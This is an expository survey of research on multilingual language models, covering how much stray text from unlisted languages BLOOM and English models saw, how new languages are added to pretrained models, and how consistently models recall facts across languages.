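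Answering a multiple-choice question in Yoruba requires a model to understand the language but not to write it. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) also tests writing, by having models translate text through a sequence of languages and back to the original. Gemini 3 Flash scored 91.0 out of 100 on sequences of high-resource languages and 75.4 on African and South American ones. The next-best model on the African and South American sequences, Qwen3.5-397B, scored 43.7. Errors accumulate over several translations, so a single translation would be better than these scores suggest. The gap between languages is still much wider than on Global-MMLU.

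## What can the models do in languages they were not meant to learn?

BLOOM's list of languages includes Chitumbuka, with about 68,000 tokens of training text. The list leaves out German, although the training text probably contained about 10,000 times as much German as Chitumbuka. BigScience did not set out to collect German, but some turned up in documents gathered for other languages.

A model can therefore have some ability in a language its developers left out. It may also handle a language that barely appears in its training data, if it has learned a close relative written in the same script. Developers can add more languages after pretraining, but the smallest languages often have too little text for that to work well.

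### What counts as a training language?

Niklas, the BigScience member who estimated how much Chitumbuka BLOOM had seen, asked colleagues how to decide which languages belonged on BLOOM's language list. One of them replied that a language was on the list if BigScience had decided in advance to represent it, found participants who knew it, and chosen sources and processing steps for it, however much of its text was in the training data. German and Japanese were not on the list because nobody had done this for them.

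That definition works for describing how BigScience built the corpus, but it makes test results harder to interpret. The same colleague accepted that any German score would need a note about the German text in the training data. Without that note, a reader might think BLOOM's ability in German came from training on other languages. A reader might also assume that BLOOM can handle Chitumbuka because the language is on the list. When the discussion began, BigScience knew of no test in Chitumbuka, though Niklas later pointed out that FLORES-200, a set of translated sentences, covers every language on the list.

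*Crosslingual Generalization through Multitask Finetuning* (Muennighoff, Wang and colleagues, 2022) measured how much of ROOTS, BLOOM's training corpus, is in languages the model was not meant to learn. It ran a language classifier on every sentence in a random 1% of the documents. The table compares some of its results with BigScience's published shares for listed languages. The token counts assume a corpus of 341 billion tokens.

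| | On BLOOM's list? | Share | Approximate tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | no | 0.54% | 1.8 billion |
| Italian | no | 0.28% | 950 million |
| German | no | 0.21% | 720 million |
| Russian | no | 0.03% | 100 million |
| Swahili | yes | 0.02% | 70 million |
| Thai | no | 0.006% | 20 million |
| Yoruba | yes | 0.006% | 20 million |
| Chitumbuka | yes | 0.00002% | 68,000 |

About half of the stray Japanese and Russian was in documents labelled as English. Another 19% of the Russian and 8% of the Japanese was in computer code, where programmers often write comments in their own language.

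The figures for unlisted languages are rough, because they count sentences and depend on an imperfect classifier. The classifier found four times as much Haitian Creole as Russian, which is hard to believe. Much of that "Haitian" was probably French or short fragments. But at any plausible error rate, German would still have more text than Chitumbuka.

### Stray text in English models

Models meant to learn only English had also done surprisingly well in other languages. Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022), in *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, suspected that the training text was not purely English. They ran a classifier on six widely used English corpora and found between 300,000 and 406 million tokens of other languages in each. They then read 200 of the flagged lines from each corpus and confirmed that most were not in English.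 Text from web crawls had the highest shares of other languages, and even C4, which its builders had filtered to keep only English, contained some.

They then tested the models on tagging parts of speech in about 50 languages. With the models' parameters frozen, the English-only RoBERTa averaged 12.5 points below XLM-RoBERTa. Fine-tuning narrowed the gap to 2.65 points. T5, also an English model, beat mBERT in German and Portuguese without fine-tuning.

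RoBERTa performed better in languages with more text in its training data. The correlation between the amount of text and performance was 0.59 for the smaller RoBERTa and 0.67 for the larger one, while the correlation between grammatical distance from English and performance was only about −0.3. Blevins and Zettlemoyer conclude that researchers should not describe such results as transfer to languages absent from the model's training data.

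The correlation does not prove that stray text caused the good scores. Languages that are common in English corpora may also have more labelled examples, which would raise their scores anyway. The correlation was weaker for BERT and T5, but their vocabularies replace many foreign characters with unknown tokens, so they could learn little from stray text in other scripts. The same limit fits the near-zero scores that English-only BERT got when Pires and colleagues tested it across scripts.

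A proper test would remove the stray text and retrain the model. Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, ran a similar test on documents that mix languages. They trained 1.35-billion-parameter models on English plus French, German or Spanish, with and without the 2% of documents that contained both languages.

| Training text | Average translation score (BLEU) |
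|---|---|
| Everything | 22.3 |
| No mixed documents | 9.8 |
| Only mixed documents with translations put back | 20.2 |
| Only mixed documents without translations put back | 12.4 |

(The last row leaves out documents in which the two languages had nothing to do with each other, such as an English article with a French notice about Flash Player.)

The documents with translations, which included thesis abstracts, dictionary entries and Airbnb listings, made up only about 0.3% of the corpus but accounted for most of the loss. Without mixed documents, the models still conveyed the gist of a sentence but lost details. One turned "He's a hero to his kids and his wife" into a German sentence about "his family and his wife".

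Other abilities barely depended on mixed documents. Without them, scores fell by less than 10% on questions whose source passage was in a different language, and changed by at most 4% on tests of understanding and reasoning. But these models were trained on tens of billions of tokens in each language, so the experiment can't show how much a model learns about a language that appears only in stray text.

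### BLOOMZ in unlisted languages

Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned BLOOM to follow instructions, using tasks in its 46 listed languages, and called the result BLOOMZ. They then tested it on new kinds of task in languages not on the list. They fine-tuned Google's mT5 in the same way to make mT0. mT5 had been pretrained on the languages missing from BLOOM's list, so mT0's results show whether the test questions are simply harder in those languages.

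| | Chance | BLOOMZ, listed | BLOOMZ, unlisted | mT0, listed by BLOOM | mT0, unlisted by BLOOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI | 33.3 | 53.0 | 45.7 | 48.2 | 48.5 |
| Choosing a cause or effect | 50 | 72.5 | 54.3 | 81.4 | 72.7 |
| Completing a story | 50 | 81.7 | 61.6 | 82.0 | 79.3 |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to | 50 | 60.1 | 56.0 | 70.5 | 70.8 |

On XNLI, BLOOMZ scored only about 3 points lower than mT0 in the unlisted languages. On the other three tests it scored 15 to 18 points lower, even though it has 13 times as many parameters. XNLI alone therefore gives too favourable a picture of BLOOMZ in these languages.

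Stray text could explain much of BLOOMZ's ability in German. ROOTS contains about 3 GB of German, well above the few hundred MiB that a model like BERT usually needs. Stray text is a weaker explanation for Thai, which has about 20 million tokens. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that BLOOMZ learned some skills that do not depend on the language.

They also considered whether a model could do well on XNLI without understanding the sentences, since two sentences might look more alike if one implies the other. In Thai, turning the first sentence into the second took an average of 79 character edits when the first implied the second, 82 when it contradicted the second and 83 when it did neither. These differences are too small to explain the scores, but there may be other shortcuts, such as matching names and numbers.

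The instructions in these tests were in English. When Muennighoff and colleagues machine-translated them into the unlisted languages, BLOOMZ's XNLI score fell to 36.5%, close to chance. BLOOMZ could partly interpret sentences in these languages, but it mostly needed English instructions to do the task.

### Languages missing from mBERT

Google took mBERT's training text from separate language editions of Wikipedia, so it contains less stray text in other languages than a web corpus would. In *When Being Unseen from mBERT is just the Beginning* (2020), Muller, Anastasopoulos and colleagues tested mBERT on 15 languages that Google had not included. They fine-tuned it on labelled examples in each language, either directly or after further pretraining on unlabelled text in that language. They compared the results with older systems that did not use a large pretrained model.

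| | Older system | mBERT | mBERT, further pretraining | The same, in Latin letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faroese, parsing | 83.1 | 84.0 | 86.4 | – |
| Maltese, parsing | 79.7 | 74.4 | 82.1 | – |
| Uyghur, parsing | 67.9 | 45.5 | 48.9 | 66.8 |
| Uyghur, names | 53.8 | 24.3 | 34.6 | 55.2 |
| Sorani Kurdish, names | 80.5 | 70.4 | 75.6 | 82.7 |
| Meadow Mari, names | 56.1 | 55.2 | 57.6 | 65.9 |
| Mingrelian, names | 48.2 | 53.6 | 68.4 | 62.6 |

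(Parsing scores are the percentage of words linked to the right word with the right grammatical relation. Scores for names are F1. Faroese and Maltese already use Latin letters.)

mBERT beat the older systems immediately in Faroese, Swiss German, Mingrelian and Naija, a Nigerian language based on English. Each has a close relative that mBERT covers in the same script. Maltese, Wolof and several others needed further pretraining first. In Uyghur, Sorani Kurdish and Sindhi, mBERT still trailed after further pretraining.

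Muller and colleagues blamed the script. Uyghur is related to Turkish, but it uses the Arabic script and Turkish uses Latin letters. They therefore replaced each Uyghur letter with the one Turkish uses for the same sound. For example, the Arabic letter for "sh" became "ş". The parsing score for Uyghur then rose by 18 points, almost to the older system's level.

Text in Latin letters is not inherently easier for a model. A model trained from scratch on Uyghur alone parsed it slightly worse in Latin letters. mBERT also did worse on Mingrelian in Latin letters, because its training data includes a related language, Georgian, in the Georgian script. Rewriting Arabic, Russian and Japanese in Latin letters lowered name-recognition scores by 2 to 7 points; mBERT had learned these languages in their own scripts.

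Script does not explain every case. Sindhi was among the hardest languages, although it uses a script similar to that of Urdu, a related language that mBERT covers. Maltese needed only further pretraining, even though it uses Latin letters and its relatives Arabic and Hebrew do not. Its many words borrowed from Italian may have helped.

### Adding languages to BLOOM

In *BLOOM+1*, Yong, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2022) tried to add eight languages to smaller versions of BLOOM, with 560 million to 7.1 billion parameters. The languages were German, Russian, Bulgarian, Greek, Turkish, Thai, Korean and Guarani, an Indigenous language of South America. BLOOM's vocabulary can represent any text as bytes, so they did not need to change it.

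"BLOOM+1: Adding Language Support to BLOOM for Zero-Shot Prompting" tested two ways to teach BLOOM a new language, either further pretraining the whole model or training only adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters inserted into a model whose original parameters stay frozen. Further pretraining worked best for the smallest model, and adapters worked best for models with 3 billion parameters or more. Further pretraining also made the models worse at XNLI in English.

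The gains were modest, at least in the small models. With adapters, the 1.1-billion-parameter model's XNLI score rose from 39.6% to 42.5% in German and from 33.4% to 37.6% in Turkish. The German score was above chance before the extra training, as one would expect if the model had learned from stray German text.

The amount of text mattered most. Seven of the languages had 75 to 160 million tokens each, and Guarani had about 1 million. Guarani scores improved only in the larger models and stayed low. In Russian, the 3-billion-parameter model did worse on XNLI after training on 1.4 or 14 million tokens than with no extra training, but it improved with 140 million. Yong and colleagues concluded that adding a language takes about 100 million tokens. Since they tested nothing between 14 and 140 million, the threshold could be much lower.

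They found that script and word order made little difference, which seems to contradict Muller and colleagues. One reason may be that BLOOM never replaces a character with an unknown token. Another may be that Muller and colleagues had only 105,000 sentences of Uyghur, and a related language probably helps most when a model has little else to learn from. Small differences between scripts would also be hard to see in scores this close to chance.

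Adding a language to BLOOMZ was harder. The smallest BLOOMZ scored about 38.5% on German XNLI. Training adapters on ordinary German text lowered its score to chance, apparently because the model had lost the ability to follow instructions. Adapters trained on BLOOM and moved to BLOOMZ did not cause this problem. Adding Russian tasks to the original mix of instructions improved the 7.1-billion-parameter model's best scores on XNLI and story completion, but using Russian tasks alone barely helped.

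### Extending XLM-RoBERTa to 511 languages

In *Glot500*, Imani, Lin and colleagues (2023) added hundreds of languages to XLM-RoBERTa Base at once. They collected text from about 150 sources and kept every combination of language and script with more than 30,000 sentences, which left 511 languages. They added 151,000 tokens to the vocabulary and continued pretraining with a sampling exponent of 0.3. The layers stayed the same size, but the new token vectors raised the parameter count from 278 million to 395 million.

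| | New languages: XLM-R Base | New: larger XLM-R | New: Glot500 | Old languages: XLM-R Base | Old: Glot500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding translations of everyday sentences | 32.6 | 33.6 | 59.8 | 66.2 | 75.0 |
| Finding translations of Bible verses | 7.4 | 7.1 | 43.2 | 54.2 | 59.0 |
| Text classification | 13.7 | 13.9 | 46.6 | 51.3 | 54.7 |
| Picking out names | 47.5 | 51.8 | 60.7 | 61.8 | 63.9 |
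| Parts of speech | 41.7 | 43.5 | 62.3 | 76.4 | 76.0 |

For languages that XLM-RoBERTa did not cover, the larger version was hardly better than Base. Training on text in those languages helped far more. Part of the 36-point gain on Bible verses probably came from that text containing much more religious writing than CC-100.

Performance in the older languages did not drop much on these tasks, and most scores rose. But the model got worse at predicting text in 69 of the 106 older combinations of language and script, which suggests some crowding or forgetting.

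Imani and colleagues used the Bible test to study why the model did better in some languages than in others. The amount of text in a language had a correlation of only 0.34 with its score. Adding the text of its three or four most similar languages raised the correlation to 0.44. They also trained separate models, each on one new language. Southern Quechua scored 33.4 in its own model and 56.2 in the shared model, which was also trained on another variety of Quechua. Wa, which has no close relative in the corpus, scored 49.6 in its own model and 46.4 in the shared one.

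The models' performance also depended on script. XLM-RoBERTa was trained on Uyghur in the Arabic script and scored 45.8 on it, but only 9.8 on Uyghur in Latin letters. Further training raised the Latin score to 62.8. XLM-RoBERTa also scored 13.6 on Hindi in Latin letters, against 67.0 in Devanagari. Imani and colleagues count Latin-letter Hindi as a new language, but CC-100 has a section for it, so this is another case where including a language in the training data did not guarantee much ability.

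### Adding a language in 2026

Chichewa, the most widely used language of Malawi, is one of BLOOM's listed languages but makes up only about 0.0001% of its training data, or roughly 340,000 tokens. In *BYOL*, Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues (2026) added Chichewa to one version of a newer model and Māori to another. They chose a method for each language based on how much text it had in FineWeb2. They considered further pretraining practical for languages with 5 million to 2 billion words, and used translation for those with less.

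To get enough Chichewa and Māori, they machine-translated English educational web pages and used a language model to clean up the existing text. They continued pretraining on this material mixed with English, then fine-tuned the model to follow instructions. To keep its other abilities, they combined its parameters with those of the original model:

$$M = G_{\text{base}} + a\,(G_{\text{chat}} - G_{\text{base}}) + b\,(E - G_{\text{base}})$$

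$G_{\text{base}}$ is the original pretrained model, $G_{\text{chat}}$ is its instruction-following version, and *E* is the model trained on the new language. Each bracket is the change that one kind of training made to the parameters, and *a* and *b* set how much of each change to keep. The combined model needs no further training.

The new models scored about 12% higher than strong multilingual models on average across 12 tests, and kept their abilities in English and other languages. The 4-billion-parameter versions beat Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. This approach avoids the shortage of text that limited Guarani, but it only works for languages with a usable translation system. The translated pages also contain that system's mistakes and cover only the topics in the English pages.

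Inuktitut, an Inuit language of Canada, had too little text even for this. Zamir and colleagues built a translation system that scored about 4 BLEU points higher than a commercial one. They used it to translate questions into English for a language model and to translate the answers back. This method was about 14% more accurate than asking the model directly in Inuktitut.

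## Do the models know the same facts in every language?

mBERT, XLM-RoBERTa and BLOOM often supply a fact correctly in one language and get it wrong in another. In one multilingual test, about half of the facts that mBERT recalled came out right in only a single language. Later work on other models found that recall depends mostly on how often the training text mentions a fact. Some facts do cross between languages, but experiments from 2026 suggest that few do, especially when the languages share few tokens.

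### Asking for one fact in two languages

A factual probe turns a fact into a sentence with a gap. Most probes start from Wikidata, a public database that stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Angela Merkel, place of birth, Hamburg". A template for the relation produces "Angela Merkel was born in ____" in English and "Angela Merkel est née à ____" in French. The model fills the gap without any fine-tuning, and passes in both languages if its most probable answers are "Hamburg" and "Hambourg".

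The French question is harder for mBERT because its vocabulary splits "Hambourg" into two tokens, "Ham" and "bourg", while "Hamburg" is a single token. A masked model fills one blank per token, so the tester has to provide two blanks, which reveals the answer's length in tokens.

In *X-FACTR*, Jiang, Anastasopoulos and colleagues (2020) tried up to five blanks in languages such as English and French and up to ten in most others, then kept the answer with the highest confidence. Setting the correct number of blanks in advance raised mBERT's accuracy by an average of 75%, so choosing the answer's length was a large part of the difficulty.

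The order of filling the blanks also affected the results. When mBERT filled all the blanks at once, it completed "The capital of India is" with "Rajasthan", but with the best method for English it answered "New Delhi". In Chinese, where almost every answer takes several tokens, accuracy rose from 2.5% to 6.8% when the model first filled the blank it was most confident about and later revised the result. The same change barely affected accuracy in English. A low score can therefore reflect how the answers were extracted as well as what the model has learned.

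In *Multilingual LAMA*, Kassner, Dufter and Schütze (2021) had mBERT rank a list of possible answers, such as every birthplace in the test, instead of filling in the blank freely. They scored each candidate by the average log-probability of its tokens. For answers of more than one token, average accuracy across languages rose from 3% to 17%. Ranking also works for BLOOM, which can score a whole sentence with each candidate in place. But a model can pick the right candidate by luck or from a hint in the question, so ranking scores should be compared with chance.

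### What mBERT and XLM-RoBERTa recalled

X-FACTR covers 23 languages and 46 relations. These are some of the results when the models filled all the blanks at once:

| | Facts tested | mBERT | XLM-RoBERTa Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 45,684 | 13.6% | 8.2% |
| French | 40,240 | 10.2% | 4.7% |
| Vietnamese | 13,642 | 8.3% | 8.5% |
| Swahili | 6,834 | 6.2% | 3.7% |
| Korean | 16,098 | 4.1% | 5.1% |
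| Hungarian | 20,438 | 2.5% | 0.9% |
| Chinese | 23,142 | 2.5% | 4.6% |
| Russian | 26,265 | 1.9% | 5.3% |
| Japanese | 25,144 | 0.9% | 2.3% |

mBERT's higher score in Swahili than in Russian doesn't mean that it learned more facts from Swahili text. The test includes a fact in a language only if Wikidata has the names in that language, and the few people and places with Swahili names are probably famous ones. The answer is a single token for 42% of the Swahili facts, compared with 13% of the Russian ones and 1% of the Chinese ones.

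Comparing the two models within a language is fairer. Jiang and colleagues concluded that mBERT was better in high-resource languages, but their figures show XLM-RoBERTa ahead in Russian, Chinese and Japanese. More surprisingly, XLM-RoBERTa Base recalled fewer facts in Swahili than mBERT, even though it was trained on far more Swahili text and scored 16 points higher on Swahili XNLI. Jiang and colleagues suggest that it may have become better at general patterns of meaning and grammar but worse at distinguishing individual names.

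*Enhancing Multilingual Language Model with Massive Multilingual Knowledge Triples* (2021) offers two other explanations: XLM-RoBERTa's larger vocabulary and its training on web text instead of Wikipedia. A larger vocabulary gives a model more wrong words to choose from, but that can't be the whole explanation, because mBERT was also more accurate in a later test that restricted both models to lists of candidates. The Wikipedia explanation is plausible because Jiang and colleagues sampled facts according to how often they appeared in summaries of Wikipedia articles, which favours a model trained only on Wikipedia.

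Kassner and colleagues tested mBERT in 53 languages. On average, they could translate only 43% of the facts into each language, so they compared mBERT's accuracy in each language with its accuracy in English on the same facts. mBERT reached at least 60% of its English accuracy in 21 of the languages, and about 20% in the lowest-scoring ones.

They also found that mBERT's answers leaned towards the country associated with the language of the question. These were its most frequent answers to "X was created in ____" for the same set of facts:

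| Language of the question | Most frequent answer | Second most frequent |
|---|---|---|
| English | Japan (170 times) | Italy (56) |
| German | Germany (217) | Japan (70) |
| Italian | Italy (167) | Japan (92) |
| Dutch | Netherlands (172) | Italy (50) |

Jiang and colleagues saw something similar when mBERT filled the gap freely. In Greek, a common wrong answer to questions about places was Athens. Italian text presumably mentions Italy more often than other countries, so "Italia" is a likely word in an Italian sentence whatever its subject.

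Choosing the answer given in the most languages raised mBERT's accuracy from 35.0% with English alone to 41.1%, above the English-only BERT's 38.5%. Kassner and colleagues infer that mBERT benefits from training on Wikipedias in many languages. Part of the gain may come from the voting itself, since a majority vote removes some errors even when all the answers draw on the same information. Pooling answers to several English wordings of each question would have been a useful comparison.

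### Accuracy and consistency

Researchers measure accuracy, the share of answers that are correct, separately from consistency, the share that stay the same when the wording or language changes. They separate the two because a model that answered "Paris" to every question about a birthplace would be perfectly consistent but usually wrong.

*Factual Consistency of Multilingual Pretrained Language Models* (Fierro and Søgaard, 2022) measured consistency within each of 46 languages. It used several templates per relation, such as "was born in" and "is originally from", and counted how many pairs led to the same answer. mBERT and the larger XLM-RoBERTa both averaged 43%. In English, mBERT was about as consistent as the English-only BERT.

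| mBERT | Same answer to both wordings | Correct answer | Same and correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 53% | 35% | 28% |
| Chinese | 51% | 27% | 20% |
| Japanese | 52% | 15% | 10% |

In the first column, mBERT looks as consistent in Japanese as in English, but this is partly because it often gave the same common wrong answer to every wording.

Jiang and colleagues found little overlap between the facts mBERT recalled in different languages, even for English and Dutch, the most similar pair they tested. Of the facts that mBERT got right in at least one of those two languages, it got only 34% right in both. Only 3% of all the facts it recalled were correct in more than five languages, and the answer to those was usually part of the subject's name. The facts it recalled in one language tended to be those mentioned most in that language's text. For example, mBERT named Tencent as the developer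 of Tencent QQ when asked in Chinese but not in English.

### Comparing whole rankings with RankC

That overlap measure counts only correct answers, so two languages in which a model knows little will always seem inconsistent. Qi, Fernández and Bisazza (2023) proposed RankC in *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models*. RankC compares how a model ranks the same candidate answers in two languages, whether or not the top one is right. Researchers still use it, for example in *A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models* (2026).

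For a question with *N* candidates, let $P@j$ be the share of the top *j* candidates that appear in both languages' top *j*. The score for the question is

$$\sum_{j=1}^{N} w_j\,P@j,\qquad w_j=\frac{e^{N-j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}e^{N-k}}$$

The weights $w_j$ add up to one and shrink quickly down the list, so agreement at the top counts most. RankC is the average score over all questions.

Qi and colleagues give the example of asking the model for the original language of *The Godfather*. In English, it ranks Italian first, then English, then Russian. In Spanish, it still ranks Italian first but puts Russian ahead of English.

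| Depth *j* | Candidates in both lists | $P@j$ | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Italian | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Italian | 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| 3 | all three | 1 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The total is 0.88, which is high even though both top answers are wrong. If the Spanish ranking had been English, Italian, Russian, the total would have been only 0.33, because the top answers would have differed.

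Qi and colleagues tested 6,792 questions in 17 languages, seven of which are on BLOOM's list. Each question had about ten candidate answers. With that many candidates, two languages that always agree on the top answer have a consistency score of at least 63%, and two random rankings score about 16% on average. The table gives the study's averages, with accuracy shown separately for the seven languages on BLOOM's list and the other ten.

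| | RankC | Accuracy, all 17 | Accuracy, 7 on BLOOM's list | Accuracy, other 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-RoBERTa (larger) | 32.0% | 32.5% | 35.2% | 30.7% |
| BLOOM, 560 million parameters | 23.1% | 21.1% | 25.4% | 18.1% |
| BLOOM, 3 billion | 25.2% | 26.0% | 34.7% | 19.9% |
| BLOOM, 7.1 billion | 26.3% | 27.8% | 38.0% | 20.7% |

Qi and colleagues conclude that a bigger model recalls more facts but is hardly more consistent across languages. The largest of these BLOOM models is 13 times the size of the smallest, but their average RankC scores differ by only 3 points. However, 115 of the 136 language pairs in that average include at least one language that BigScience didn't set out to cover. Accuracy in those languages barely rose with size either, so the average is little help in judging whether size improves consistency between languages BigScience did set out to cover, such as French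 and Arabic. Qi and colleagues also didn't test the full 176-billion-parameter BLOOM.

Shared vocabulary predicted consistency much better than grammar did. For XLM-RoBERTa in the 17 languages, RankC had a correlation of 0.80 with the share of tokens two languages have in common, 0.42 with how closely related they are, and almost none with similarity of grammar. When Qi and colleagues measured token overlap on separate text, its correlation with RankC was still 0.79. Russian and Ukrainian were BLOOM's most consistent pair, but the two versions of a question about where David Cameron worked had few tokens in common, and the 3-billion-parameter model answered London when asked in Russian and Moscow when asked in Ukrainian.

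This correlation has more than one possible cause. If two languages spell a name the same way, a fact learned in one may be available in the other. But a model may also rank a name high in both languages simply because the name is common, without using any fact.

To test this more directly, Qi and colleagues edited BLOOM's parameters so that it would complete the English sentence "Steve Jobs worked for" with "Microsoft". They then measured how the model divided probability between Apple and Microsoft in other languages. Apple's share fell from 93% to 12% in Spanish and from 99% to 24% in Vietnamese, but only from 95% to 81% in Hungarian and from 99% to 91% in Greek. Five other edits followed the same pattern.

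The names used the same tokens in all the languages, so shared names alone can't explain the difference. Spanish and Vietnamese had high RankC scores with English, while Hungarian and Greek had low ones. But only Spanish and Vietnamese are on BLOOM's list of training languages, so the edit may have failed to spread to Hungarian and Greek because BLOOM barely handles them.

### Facts that differ by culture

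A probe that uses the same questions in every language is limited to people, places and things that have names in all of them, which favours those known in the West. Other tests cover customs that vary by country. *GeoMLAMA* (Yin, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) contains questions about the United States, China, India, Iran and Kenya, such as the usual colour of a wedding dress in each, with every question written in English, Chinese, Hindi, Persian and Swahili.

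The 11 models tested, including mBERT and both sizes of XLM-RoBERTa, mostly scored between 30% and 40%, 2 to 15 points above chance. Each answer's score was reduced by its score in the same sentence without the country's name, so that words would not rank highest just because they are common.

Questions about a country often got better results in another language than in the country's own. Across the models, Persian most often gave the best results for the United States, and English did for China and India. Yin and colleagues suggest that people rarely write down what everyone around them already knows, so an English article is more likely than a Chinese one to explain that rice is a staple food in China.

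Their evidence for this is thin. They found the words for China, rice and staple food together 25 times in English Wikipedia and three times in the much smaller Chinese one, a similar rate in both. They also tested each combination of country and language with only about 25 distinct questions, not counting paraphrases. XLM-RoBERTa Base partly contradicts the general finding, since it answered questions about China best in Chinese, and Persian tied for best on questions about Iran.

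Hupkes and Bogoychev (2025) used a larger set of local questions in *MultiLoKo*, with 500 in each of 31 languages. None of the 11 models they tested did well, and changing the language of the question had a substantial effect. Replacing local questions with ones translated from English could change the best models' scores by more than 20 points.

### Did the fact cross over?

A model that correctly names France's capital in Korean may have learned the fact from Korean text, or it may have learned it from English text and transferred it to Korean. Probing a finished model can't distinguish between these explanations. Since 2025, several groups have instead traced facts through the training text or controlled which facts it contained.

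In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) followed 1,197 facts in 12 languages through the training of OLMo, a 7-billion-parameter model trained mostly on English. For each fact, they counted the documents that mention both the subject and the object. In every language they examined, the model was more likely to recall facts with a higher count. Across all languages together, the logarithm of that number had a correlation of 0.93 with the probability of recall.

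Frequency predicts recall of individual facts less well than that figure suggests. Liu and colleagues also tried to predict recall with a cutoff in each language, counting a fact as learned if it appeared often enough in the training text. This was right for 84% of facts in Greek but only 60% in Spanish. In Greek, Korean and Chinese, OLMo nearly always recalled the frequent facts, and almost all the errors were rare facts that it also recalled.

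Liu and colleagues attribute most of these exceptions to transfer from English, where the same facts were common. The model's vectors for the exceptions were also closer to their English counterparts than the vectors for rare facts it got wrong were to theirs. But many exceptions involved relations with few possible answers, such as a country's continent or a person's religion, where a model can often guess correctly. Liu and colleagues didn't remove any facts from the training text, so they could not rule out guessing.

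Goldman, Shaham and Malkin (2025), in *ECLeKTic*, tested whether facts transfer between languages. They wrote questions about topics with a Wikipedia article in only one of 12 languages, then translated the questions into the other 11. The best of the eight models they tested struggled to answer in the other languages, even when they could answer in the original one. The facts may still appear elsewhere on the web in those languages, which would make transfer look stronger than it is. A more serious limitation is that such topics tend to be obscure or local, so better-known facts might transfer more easily.

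*Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (Oji, Braun and colleagues, 2026) included well-known facts and controlled the training text. The researchers took a 572-million-parameter model trained on English and continued training it on Persian web text, after removing 500 chosen facts from that text. In the strictest version, they deleted every sentence that named a fact's subject. Most of the facts the model had learned in English then did not transfer to Persian.

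Deleting only sentences that named both the subject and the object wasn't enough, because the remaining text still helped the model find the answer. Liu and colleagues' method may have the same problem. Even when few documents in a language match a fact, the model may be able to infer it from other documents in that language, so some apparent transfer between languages may not be transfer at all.

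Transfer also looked much stronger when the wrong answers were chosen at random than when they were all plausible, such as other Iranian cities for an Iranian poet's birthplace. If the options are Shiraz, Berlin, Lima and Tokyo, a model can choose Shiraz from the poet's name alone. Facts about Persian subjects hardly transferred, mostly because English text rarely mentions those subjects. Frequent mention in English made transfer more likely but didn't guarantee it.

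Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, used invented facts, so that they knew exactly how often the model had seen each one. They trained models from scratch on two languages in equal amounts and inserted documents about 2,048 facts, such as a fictional company that sells silver-plated bicycles. Each fact appeared 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in each language. They then fitted

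$$\text{accuracy}_A=c+b_A N_A+b_B N_B$$

where $N_A$ and $N_B$ are the number of times a fact appeared in languages *A* and *B*. The ratio $b_B/b_A$ measures how much one appearance in language *B* helps the model answer in language *A*, relative to an appearance in *A* itself. They averaged this ratio over both directions.

In a model with 360 million parameters, the ratio was 0.9% for English and Arabic and 1.9% for English and Russian. At 0.9%, a thousand appearances in one language raise accuracy about as much as nine in the other. A model with 7 billion parameters reached 5.9%. These percentages are approximate because the formula assumes that accuracy rises in a straight line with the number of appearances, but the gains shrink as appearances accumulate.

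They then trained models on two copies of English that used separate sets of tokens, much like the earlier experiments with Fake-English. The ratio was about zero, even with 7 billion parameters. When they forced matching tokens to share half of their vector, the ratio rose to 82.7%. This result supports Qi and colleagues' view that shared tokens matter for facts, and it doesn't rely on a correlation between natural languages.

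The result is hard to reconcile with the Fake-English models, which lost only about one point on XNLI when their languages shared no characters. Judging whether one sentence implies another is a general skill that a model can learn from millions of sentences, while far fewer sentences mention a particular company's product. But the earlier models also filled in blanks rather than predicting the next token, and their developers fine-tuned them before testing, so the type of knowledge may not be the only reason for the difference.

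Separate tokens aren't the only barrier between natural languages either. When Gaber and colleagues replaced Arabic words with English ones from a dictionary, so that both languages used the same tokens, the ratio rose only to 12.6%. *Beyond the Rosetta Stone* (2025) found that transfer can vary by type of fact within one model. A small model trained on artificial languages answered perfectly about both years and cities in the language where it had seen the facts, but in the other language it answered perfectly only about years.

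### Could the probes be at fault?

A wrong answer might only mean that the question was badly worded. Translators often can't find one version of a template that fits every name. English uses "in" for any country, but French needs "à Chypre", "au Mexique" and "en Inde", so a single French template will be ungrammatical for some countries.

Native speakers' corrections to the translated templates have made less difference than this objection suggests. In Kassner and colleagues' tests, accuracy with free filling rose from 18.1% to 20.9% in German, from 5.4% to 6.2% in Hindi and from 0.4% to 0.7% in Japanese after speakers corrected and rephrased the templates. Fierro and Søgaard's reviewers rejected 16% of the translated templates and amended another 20%, but the corrections changed results by only a point or two in a couple of languages.

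In X-FACTR, which adjusts each sentence for gender and case, native speakers judged 90.5% of the Yoruba sentences correct, compared with 81.9% of the Russian ones. Poor wording is therefore unlikely to explain mBERT's low Yoruba score, which was 3.2% when the model filled in its most confident predictions first.

Small details in the test sentences can affect accuracy more than translation errors do. Removing the full stop at the end of each sentence raised mBERT's accuracy in Chinese from 22% to 27% and lowered it in English from 37% to 35%. To account for this, Oji and colleagues had a native speaker write five Persian templates for each relation and averaged the scores. Accuracy varied by at most 5.2 points between templates.

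*How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (2024) accepted alternative names for an answer, dropped questions that contained the answer (such as who develops Microsoft Outlook) and kept only facts available in every language. Large gaps between languages remained even with these controls. mT5 recalled 40.0% of the facts in English, 30.4% in Spanish and 8.7% in Japanese.

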